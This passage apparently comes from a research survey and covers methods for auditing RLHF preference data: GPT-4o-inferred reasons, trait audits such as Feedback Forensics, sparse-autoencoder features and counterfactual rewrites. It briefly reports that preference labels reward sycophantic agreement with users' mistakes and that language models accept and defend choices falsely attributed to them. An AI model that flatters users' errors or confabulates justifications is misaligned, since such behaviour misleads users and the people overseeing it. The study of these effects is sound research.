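GPT-4o answered a separate question for each domain. Each question included the prompt, the preferred answer and the dispreferred answer, and stated that "an arbitrary person" had labelled them. In the tone domain, for example, GPT-4o was instructed to reason step by step about which element of tone this person probably liked, then select one of the five options. For background knowledge, the question was what level of knowledge would make the user prefer the chosen answer.

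For the pair about ibuprofen and paracetamol, GPT-4o might select format, formal, safety, novice and depth. Even if the judge cared only about the advice for people with kidney disease, the pair would still count once in every domain.

Depth accounted for 65.5% of the selections in informativeness, formal for 38.8% in tone, accuracy for 37.6% in harmlessness and format for 36.2% in style. With five options, an even split would be 20% each. Kim and colleagues give exact figures for only one sub-feature per domain, the one whose share changed most in a later step. With more than half of the selections, depth must be the most common option in its domain, but the other three may not be the most common in theirs.

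These percentages compare sub-features within one domain. They cannot show whether informativeness mattered more to the judge than tone, because GPT-4o had to name a reason in both domains. A 65.5% share for depth also does not mean that depth decided 65.5% of the choices.

### Predicting the reason from the prompt alone

Kim and colleagues also wanted to assign sub-features to new prompts that had no labelled answers yet, as part of a training method called preference feature preservation (PFP). They trained five classifiers, one per domain, to predict GPT-4o's selection from the prompt alone, using versions of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with about 300 million parameters. They tested the classifiers on 917 examples held out from the original 10,000.

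| Domain | Sub-feature | Share in GPT-4o's selections | Share in the classifier's predictions | Classifier accuracy over all five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Format | 36.2% | 44.5% | 49.6% |
| Tone | Formal | 38.8% | 43.2% | 50.7% |
| Harmlessness | Accuracy | 37.6% | 44.5% | 51.2% |
| Background knowledge | Novice | 10.7% | 7.2% | 53.5% |
| Informativeness | Depth | 65.5% | 82.0% | 68.8% |

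The classifier for informativeness has the highest accuracy, but it is only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than always answering "depth", which would be right about 65.5% of the time. With 917 test examples, the margin of error is about 3 points, so this gain is barely distinguishable from zero. For style, tone and harmlessness, the classifiers beat the same kind of constant answer by at most 12 to 14 points.

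Kim and colleagues attribute the moderate accuracy to the small training set and to the dominance of a few sub-features. A classifier based on a 7-billion-parameter model did worse in every domain. More data would not fully solve the problem, because the prompt does not contain the answers. A judge comparing two answers about ibuprofen may choose for accuracy if one gives a wrong dose, or for depth if both doses are right. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a classifier that uses only the prompt cannot tell them apart.

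The classifiers also made common sub-features more common and the rare one rarer. Kim and colleagues describe averaging the predicted probabilities. Averages from a well-calibrated classifier should stay near 65.5% if the new prompts resemble the old ones, so a rise to 82.0% would suggest that the classifier was overconfident or that the prompts differed. The pattern would be expected if they had instead counted only the most likely option for each prompt, since a classifier that gave depth a 65% chance every time would then answer "depth" every time.

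KL divergence expresses the size of this shift in one number. Treat informativeness as having only two options, depth and everything else, with GPT-4o's selections as $P$ and the classifier's predictions as $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.6547\ln\frac{0.6547}{0.8204}+0.3453\ln\frac{0.3453}{0.1796}\approx-0.148+0.226=0.078$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Merging the other four sub-features can only hide differences between them, so the divergence over all five is at least 0.078. PFP's final rebalancing step moved depth's share to 61.4%, which reduces the two-option divergence to about 0.004.

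A shift of nearly 17 percentage points thus produces a divergence that looks small. The divergence increases much more when an option disappears. If the classifier had answered "depth" for every prompt, the share of "depth" would have risen by only another 18 points, but the divergence would have been infinite, because the classifier would have given zero probability to sub-features that GPT-4o did select.

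### What a forced choice can hide

GPT-4o had no option for "none of these" or "tone made no difference". When both answers to a prompt were equally formal, it still had to name a tone, and "formal" was an obvious choice because it correctly described the preferred answer. Some of the 38.8% may therefore reflect how often language models write formally, rather than a preference for formal answers.

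A simple control would be to swap the labels marking which answer was preferred and ask GPT-4o again. If it selected "formal" both times, its selection would describe the pair of answers rather than the reason for the preference. Kim and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the distribution depends on the labels.

The list also lacks an option for preferring long answers, though it includes conciseness under style. Lee and colleagues did include "verbose/lengthy" among the values they wrote for Janus. GPT-4o would probably record a preference for long answers as depth. But a long answer isn't necessarily thorough, and length is one of the features that developers most want to detect, so this gap makes the 65.5% hard to interpret.

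Janus puts accuracy in the harmlessness domain, where it covers grammar and spelling as well as factual mistakes. For a question about sorting a list in Python, safety and morality hardly apply, and accuracy may be the only harmlessness option that fits. Its 37.6% share is therefore no evidence that the judge was worried about harm. A preference for correct information is also counted under harmlessness, because the informativeness domain has no option for correctness.

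GPT-4o had to infer how much background knowledge the person behind each choice had. This is an odd question to ask about UltraFeedback, because its labels come from GPT-4 rather than a person.

UltraFeedback's separate ratings make it possible to check some of the inferred reasons. If its selections are sound, GPT-4o should select "accuracy" more often when the chosen answer has the higher truthfulness rating. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison either.

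Such checks matter because the preference labels themselves can be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after release, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Kim and colleagues used a cleaned release of the data. But a model that must always select a reason would also have given one for every faulty label, and its output would not have shown that the labels were wrong.

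### Open-ended reasons for human votes

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used a less restrictive method to audit human votes from Chatbot Arena. It started with 33,000 conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and did not end in a tie. It also told GPT-4o which answer had won, but let the model list one or more reasons in its own words. Most votes received two reasons.

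This produced 4,469 different reasons. GPT-4o grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Those 21 cover more than 89% of the original reasons. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). The presence of both thoroughness and conciseness suggests that voters sometimes want more detail and sometimes less.

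The 39% for thoroughness and the 65.5% for depth do not show that GPT-4 favors detail more than people do, because GPT-4o classified the reasons differently. For depth, it had to choose from a list of five options, whereas for thoroughness it had to write the reasons itself, without a list. The two figures also rest on prompts and answers from different sources.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the reasons with 50 online raters, who each looked at 20 pairs. The raters learned which answer other people had chosen and marked every reason that might explain that choice. The six options were the reason GPT-4o had given for that pair, four reasons taken from other parts of the data, and "other reason(s)". Raters marked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Three language models given the same task marked GPT-4o's reason more than 90% of the time.

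The test does not justify the researchers' inference that their 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. The raters had not cast the original votes, so they too were guessing why someone else had preferred an answer. They were also shown five ready-made explanations, and raters who found one of these plausible had little reason to mark "other". The test does show that GPT-4o's reasons seem sensible to people who look at the same pair, and that they fit the pair better than reasons picked at random from the dataset. PFP's inferred reasons have had no comparable check.

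### How well models recover stated reasons

A stricter test compares a model's reasons with the annotators' written reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their choices. The researchers sampled 250 examples each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-5 to split every explanation into separate, concrete points, then kept the examples with three to seven points.

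Nineteen language models then compared the same answers, each listing five reasons and picking a winner. Another model matched these reasons to the annotators' points, using each reason at most once. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the annotators' points that its reasons matched. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching.

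Models that picked the winner with similar accuracy could give very different reasons. One example compared two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotator noted that the losing set left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the winning set omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini picked the same winner but found none of them. It gave credit for emojis, clear labels and a heading that stated fewer than 100 characters, but it did not check the count.

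The 0.4 figure is not an error rate for Kim and colleagues' audit. In the audit, GPT-4o was told which answer had won and had to find only a broad category, which is easier than naming a specific flaw. The metric also has a ceiling, since five reasons can match at most five of an annotator's seven points. On the other hand, GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, was among the weaker performers. No one has directly measured how often GPT-4o selects the right sub-feature.

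In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models to pick the right winner without rewarding them for good reasons. The models' reasons then shifted from specific evidence to general remarks, such as that one response "is more detailed". The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. If GPT-4o has a similar habit, it might choose "depth" whenever it could not identify the real reason, which would make depth's share too high. Comparing GPT-4o's selections with written explanations would test this conjecture.

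### When the judges' own reasons are uncertain

People also find it hard to agree on the reasons behind preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of annotator disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories, such as verbosity, format and an ambiguous prompt. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

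That is only moderate agreement among people who had designed the categories. The test was strict, because two researchers counted as agreeing only if they marked exactly the same set of causes. The frequencies of the ten causes add up to about 160% in each dataset, so the researchers often marked more than one cause for a disagreement. The study concerns why judges differ, which may be harder to determine than why one judge chose an answer. Still, a scheme that allows one sub-feature per domain cannot record that a judge liked both the depth and the practicality of an answer.

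The reasons judges give for their preferences can also be wrong. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants compared pairs of AI-written answers and explained each choice on a separate page. In one trial out of five, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant who didn't report it had chosen an answer that links Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

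The experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. It does not prove that the original choices had no reason behind them. The page showed only one answer, without the other for comparison, and some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice. An explanation written immediately after an undisturbed choice, as annotators might give for a dataset, is probably more reliable than one written after a swap, but Wu's results don't measure how much more reliable.

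Language models can also defend choices they did not make. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Most detected the error when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the choice, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In the PFP audit, GPT-4o was explaining someone else's choice rather than its own, but it also worked from a label without any reasoning, which is another reason to use the swapped-label control.

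Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often give an answer because the task requires one, or form an opinion on the spot from details of the question. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority judgement about whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The correct reason for labels like these would often be "none of these", and forcing a choice among other reasons makes them look like preferences for accuracy or safety.

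### An uneven distribution may still be appropriate

A 65.5% share for depth would not by itself establish a bias, even if all of GPT-4o's selections were right. Many requests to language models call for depth, such as explaining a tax rule or comparing two treatments. Calling the share skewed would require a target for depth, and the 20% that an even split would give is not an obvious one.

The reasons that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected vary by topic in ways that seem sensible. Engagement and originality are most common in creative writing, while humour hardly ever appears in computer science. A single total for the dataset hides this variation. The same total could come from judges who want depth only where it helps or from judges who want it everywhere.

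*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes an audit that helps developers see whether the labels reward a concept only in suitable contexts or across the whole dataset, in which case the concept may be a spurious cue. The audit groups the data by topic and measures how strongly the labels in each group select for or against the concept in the answers. It keeps only the effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

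PFP's classifier, which predicts GPT-4o's selection from the prompt, hardly improved on answering "depth" every time. This result fits a preference for depth regardless of the question, because the prompt should help predict the selection if judges wanted depth only for some kinds of prompt. It also fits a weak classifier, or a GPT-4o that selects "depth" by default. A better test would compare pairs whose prompts need one fact, such as the year a bridge opened, with pairs whose prompts ask for an explanation. If depth had the same share in both groups and the swapped-label control ruled out a default answer, the evidence for a bias would be much stronger than the overall 65.5% alone. Another check is to compare the two answers in each pair trait by trait, which doesn't require guessing the judge's reason.

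## Audits that compare the two answers in each pair

Judging which of two answers is more formal is easier than explaining why somebody preferred one of them. A language model can compare their formality without knowing which answer won, and researchers can then count how often the more formal answer was the winner. Hiding the winner removes one weakness of GPT-4o's forced choices, since the model cannot attribute the preference to formality merely because the winning answer happened to be formal.

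### Strength as wins minus losses

Findeis and colleagues audit datasets in this way with their toolkit, Feedback Forensics. They compiled 40 traits from earlier research and from online discussions of how models behave, covering format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. For each pair, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers and picks the one that shows a trait more, or selects "both" or "neither". A trait's relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picks one answer. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the judge chose the same answer. Strength combines the two:

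$$\text{strength}=\kappa\times\text{relevance},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-0.5}{1-0.5}$$

Here $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa with the chance level fixed at 0.5. Suppose Gemini labels one answer as more structured in 85 of 100 pairs, and the judges chose that answer in 51 of the 85, or 60%. Then $\kappa=0.1/0.5=0.2$, and the strength is $0.2\times0.85=0.17$. If the judges' labels contain no ties, strength also equals the trait's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example, the more structured answer won 51 times and lost 34 times, which gives $(51-34)/100=0.17$. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

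The usual version of Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the answer stored first. That would be a mistake here, because Gemini sees the answers in random order. In MultiPref, 77% of the preference labels favour the answer stored second, and the usual version would shrink the strength of conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

### Results for Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM

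In a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024, structured formatting has the highest strength, followed by verbosity and then factual correctness. Examples and confident statements each have a strength of 0.10. Conciseness, an avoidant tone (−0.07), refusals (−0.05) and admissions of uncertainty (−0.05) are at the low end.

The table compares these results with the human labels in MultiPref and PRISM. The percentage after each strength is how often the answer with more of the trait won when the trait was relevant. These percentages are calculated from the kappa values of Findeis and colleagues.

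| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More concise | −0.09 (40%) | −0.29 (28%) | −0.23 (36%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.07 (76%) | 0.13 (76%) |
| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| More formal | 0.03 (53%) | 0.08 (62%) | 0.17 (65%) |
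| More casual | 0.02 (60%) | 0.01 (60%) | −0.05 (35%) |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 (13%) | 0.01 (59%) | −0.05 (34%) |

Verbose answers win in all three datasets. Politeness makes almost no difference on Chatbot Arena but clearly helps in the other two. PRISM's participants also reward formal language and mark down casual language. They were discussing controversial topics, which may explain this better than any difference between them and the people in the other datasets.

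Strength and win rate can rank datasets differently. Formatting has nearly twice the strength in Chatbot Arena that it has in PRISM, mainly because answers differ in structure in 71% of Arena pairs and only 20% of PRISM pairs. When answers do differ, the structured one wins more often in PRISM (73% of the time, compared with 62% in Arena). A Bradley-Terry reward model responds to the win rate. All else being equal, it would add $\ln(0.62/0.38)\approx0.49$ to the score of a structured answer if trained on Arena, and $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx0.99$ if trained on PRISM. PRISM would give it fewer pairs to learn this from, but the smaller strength is still misleading about what training would reward.

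Weighting by relevance matters most for rare traits. Refusal has a strength of only −0.05 on Chatbot Arena, yet the answer that refuses wins just 13% of the pairs concerned. Findeis and colleagues weight by relevance deliberately. Without the weighting, "is more offensive" would be the most favoured trait on Chatbot Arena, with a kappa of 0.74, although it applies to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. The weighting is reasonable for a general summary, but a developer worried about safety would still want to know that the more offensive answer won 87% of those 70 pairs, which is not apparent from the trait's strength of 0.005.

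### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Audits of single traits are older than this toolkit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing human preference data and found that judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. The labels were therefore a likely source of sycophancy, alongside the training method.

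Feedback Forensics measures a narrower trait, agreeing with the user even when the user is factually wrong. By the same calculation from kappa, the answer that does this more wins about 65% of the relevant pairs on Chatbot Arena, 46% in PRISM and 32% in MultiPref. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The gap between Chatbot Arena and MultiPref fits this conjecture, because Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, while MultiPref's annotators judged answers to prompts from existing datasets. PRISM does not fit it well, because its participants also wrote their own prompts but slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The evidence is thin, because the trait is relevant in only 2–5% of pairs and is recorded only when Gemini detects the user's mistake.

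### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

The differences between MultiPref's judges over verbosity extend to other traits, as Findeis and colleagues found when they compared the same sets of labels:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
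| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three kinds of judge favour the same traits. The experts generally favour them least and GPT-4-Turbo most. The two sets within each human group differ by at most 0.02. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler rules, which traits such as length can capture more fully.

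Noise in the experts' labels could produce much the same pattern. If a fifth of a judge's labels were random, every strength would fall by a fifth, and GPT-4-Turbo's 0.38 for verbosity would become 0.30. Uniform noise could explain a good part of the difference but not all of it, because it would lower every strength by the same proportion, and the experts' strengths range from 62% to 83% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Experts would score low on this measure whether they looked past the formatting or were merely inconsistent.

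### How reliable is the AI annotator?

Every figure so far depends on Gemini's judgements of the traits. To check them, two of the researchers labelled ten traits in 101 Arena pairs without seeing Gemini's labels. When both the researchers and Gemini marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting, but only 64% for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on correctness 90% of the time, so the low agreement seems to be due to Gemini.

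This makes the 0.11 for factual correctness on Chatbot Arena hard to trust. In the same data, Gemini's judgments of correctness tend to coincide with its judgments of structure, length, examples and confidence. Better answers may have all of these properties, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's biases may exaggerate the connection. If Gemini is more likely to rate an answer as correct when it has headings, the results will count some of the voters' preference for headings as a preference for correctness.

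The results on tone also call for caution. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a separate comparison of models, one model's measured strength for casual language rose from 0.03 to 0.63. Even verbosity results can depend on the tool. Using 1,000 MultiPref pairs and the same underlying language model, Feedback Forensics measured 0.23 for verbosity, while VibeCheck (Dunlap et al., 2025) measured about zero. The two tools agreed on the direction of the effect for eight of ten traits. A word count would be a useful check, at least for length.

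### Finding the features in the data

An audit with a fixed list of traits can only detect those its compilers thought to include. For example, none of the 40 traits concerns environmental sustainability, which is one of the strongest predictors in the Community Alignment data. Movva and colleagues avoid this limitation by deriving the features from the answers. They applied their method to seven datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

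The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 components per dataset, with an average of only four active for any one pair. Because so few can be active at once, each component tends to represent one recognisable kind of difference and so serves as a feature. Its value is positive if the first answer has more of the feature, negative if the second has more, and zero if the pair does not differ in that respect.

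At this point a feature is only a number. To name it, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs in which the value is large and have it describe what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". They do this five times with different examples. They then use GPT-5 mini to apply each description to 300 other pairs, and keep the description whose labels correlate best with the feature's values. If that correlation is not statistically significant, they discard the feature. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so the names are loose summaries, and the researchers advise reading examples before relying on a name.

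The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, which estimates the probability that the first answer wins:

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which gives the 19-point gain for Markdown formatting on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's developers have a similar aim in adjusting the site's rankings. Findeis and colleagues note that the developers introduced controls for Markdown style, and later for sentiment, so that a model gains less from these features alone.

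Controlling for length can also remove too much. If judges prefer thorough answers and thorough answers are longer, the regression attributes part of that preference to length. The adjusted effect of formatting measures whether formatting predicts the choice beyond what length already predicts, and it is not necessarily closer than the unadjusted effect to what the judges cared about.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

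The autoencoder and the naming step don't use the preference labels, so they find only the differences between the offered answers, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. The regression then identifies which of these differences predict the label, and these are the expressed preferences. A developer can therefore examine the measurable preferences before paying for labels, and generate new answers if an important kind of difference is missing.

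The share of named features that predict the labels ranges from 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena to 29 of 31 in Community Alignment, with 13 of 23 in PRISM and 15 of 24 in HH-RLHF. The differences are partly due to size, since Community Alignment is the largest dataset and more data makes smaller effects detectable.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with a trained reward model to see how much of the predictable signal the features capture. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On Chatbot Arena, the features reach 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a few differences that can be named account for nearly everything the reward model learns. On HH-RLHF, the figures are 0.587 and 0.789. The features miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset, so an audit that finds nothing alarming among them would be weak reassurance.

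Another check uses annotators' written explanations. In 5,000 examples from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features seem to capture things that people notice. However, the test counted a match whether the annotator praised the feature or complained about it.

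### Where the datasets contradict each other

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting are preferred in every dataset. Most other preferences appear in only one or a few datasets. The examples below include two datasets not mentioned earlier. One is a collection of Reddit comments in which the comment with far more upvotes counts as chosen, and the other is PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. All effects are measured with length held constant.

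| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
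| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions without turning to ethics or philosophy | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

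On controversial topics, PRISM's participants preferred a substantive discussion in a neutral tone. They disliked answers that declined to take any position and answers that took one too firmly.

The autoencoder learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so these rows are not directly comparable. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge twelve general features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets, then ran the same regression. An informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis clearly raises the win rate on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of all twelve features. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lower it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and stress harms, but Community Alignment's annotators do not.

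Both audits find that whether refusals are preferred depends on the dataset. Movva and colleagues find the 31-point penalty for refusals on Chatbot Arena, but in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, answers that comply with harmful requests lose. Feedback Forensics, using different methods and some different datasets, finds that the refusing answer wins 13% of the relevant pairs on Chatbot Arena, 34% in PRISM and 59% in MultiPref. Some of this variation must come from the prompts. Refusing to discuss abortion differs from refusing to help with a crime, and MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

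The two audits agree less well on informality. On Chatbot Arena, Feedback Forensics gives both formal and casual language a slightly positive strength, while Movva and colleagues report a strong preference for informality. Their informal category includes jokes and emojis, and they left out mathematics and coding prompts, where users rarely want jokes. Their length control may also matter. If formal answers tend to be longer, they could be winning votes because of their length, and Feedback Forensics would attribute those votes to formality.

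These conflicts matter because developers often train on several datasets at once. Suppose informal answers win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. If the reward model cannot distinguish the datasets, it learns no preference about tone, although both groups of judges had one. If it can distinguish them by their prompts, it may unintentionally learn to favor informal answers on some subjects and formal answers on others. The dataset each comparison came from is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

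Annotators within one dataset can differ just as much. For a subset of Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each coefficient varies from person to person. The average coefficient for writing in prose instead of lists is −0.37, one of the strongest preferences in the dataset. Its standard deviation is 0.42, about twice that of the next most divisive features, and the preference varies with age, gender and education.

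### Principles and patterns proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose the features. In Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and colleagues, the model suggests principles that might explain the choices in individual preference pairs. The method groups similar principles, keeps a sample from the groups, and tests how well each one predicts the labels. The most predictive principles form a short "constitution" for the dataset.

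Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using ten features from each method on each of five datasets. When they ran separate regressions for each method, 43 of their own 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and they missed the formatting and unsafe preferences on Chatbot Arena. When both methods' features were in the same regression, 34 of Movva and colleagues' features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's still contributed, so each method found something that the other had missed.

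Developers of a competing method ran that comparison, but Findeis and colleagues also had mixed results with their older tool. On 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, only three of 400 candidate principles passed testing for the expert labels and five for the non-expert labels, with no overlap between the two lists. Lists like these make it hard to compare groups of judges, which is one reason to prefer fixed traits for that purpose. However, finding principles from the data showed that the fixed list may lack a trait for level of detail.

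*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". The code gives the same result every time, so the audit does not depend on an AI annotator's reading of each example. However, code handles words and layout much better than politeness or tone. The language model proposes patterns without seeing any labels, and a pattern counts only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.

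A further stage of the method tests whether a trained model uses a pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and the researchers check whether the trained model's prediction changes. They tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern in MNLI is that the word "never" is associated with contradiction. The results show that models trained on the same skewed data can pick up different parts of the skew. Of ten patterns found in the data, the small language model BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, another small model, relied on six.

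Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in the preference data of RewardBench 2, but only as a case study of the discovery and validation stages. Their MNLI results are the more useful warning for preference audits. A reward model may learn a trait that predicts the labels, but someone still has to test the model to find out whether it did.

### Correlated traits and unknown intentions

None of these audits can establish that judges like headings, even where headings clearly predict their choices. Suppose that judges care only about correctness and choose the more correct answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that the answer with more structure is the more correct one in 70% of pairs, perhaps because stronger models use more headings. The structured answer then wins

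$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$$

of the comparisons. That is the win rate of structured formatting on Chatbot Arena, and in this example it arises without any preference for formatting.

Including both formatting and correctness in one regression would separate their effects if the audit measured both accurately. Movva and colleagues' single-feature regressions control only for length, and text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Gemini's correctness labels match human judgement only 64% of the time, so a regression that controlled for them would still attribute much of the effect of correctness to formatting.

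Annotators in Community Alignment probably penalised sustainability because the advice was irrelevant, rather than because they were hostile to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues arrived at this explanation by looking at the pairs. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. When another wanted help with building a website, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility also seems unlikely because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

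A reward model does not have access to that explanation, so it may learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even when the question is about reducing household emissions. The HH-RLHF annotators may have wanted useful answers whenever the language model could give one, but their labels also fit a rule against ever admitting doubt, which a reward model could learn instead. An audit of correlations is well suited to finding such risks, because a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced the judges. The audit is much less suited to determining whether the judges were biased.

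Some influences on the labels may not be visible in the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators working under lasting stress could come to reward different answers, such as ones that offer emotional validation sooner. If a whole workforce shared the same conditions, the shift would not average out. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence that the shift has happened. If it did happen, a trait audit would record a preference for warm answers but could not show whether the same people would prefer them when rested.

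To find out whether headings themselves sway a judge or a reward model, researchers need counterfactual pairs that differ only in their headings.

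## Rewriting experiments: what happens when only one feature changes

Counterfactual pairs are easy to make for headings, because anyone can add headings without changing the rest of the text. If a reward model then scores the answer higher, the headings must be the reason. But making an answer longer, more technical or more flattering means rewriting it. Researchers usually have a language model do this, and it tends to change other things too.

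### Rewriting the answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to use such imperfect rewrites. They want to know the average effect of a feature on the reward:

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1))-r(x,y(0))\big]$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same answer with and without the feature. The obvious estimate, which compares each original answer with one rewrite, can be wrong because GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, also corrected spelling mistakes whatever the instruction. One test used a feature that should not affect a film review's score: whether the review starts with a vowel. A review full of scrambled words started with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing these two would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to start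 with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero.

In the RATE protocol, a language model rewrites each answer to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. Researchers compare these two rewrites and leave out the original. Suppose the reward is a sum $a(w)+b(\xi)$, where $w$ is the feature and $\xi$ stands for everything the rewriter may alter by accident. Comparing a rewrite with the original would also measure the difference in $b$ between rewritten and original text. Both rewrites have gone through the same process, so their $b$ terms cancel on average. This requires that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward does not depend on the feature.

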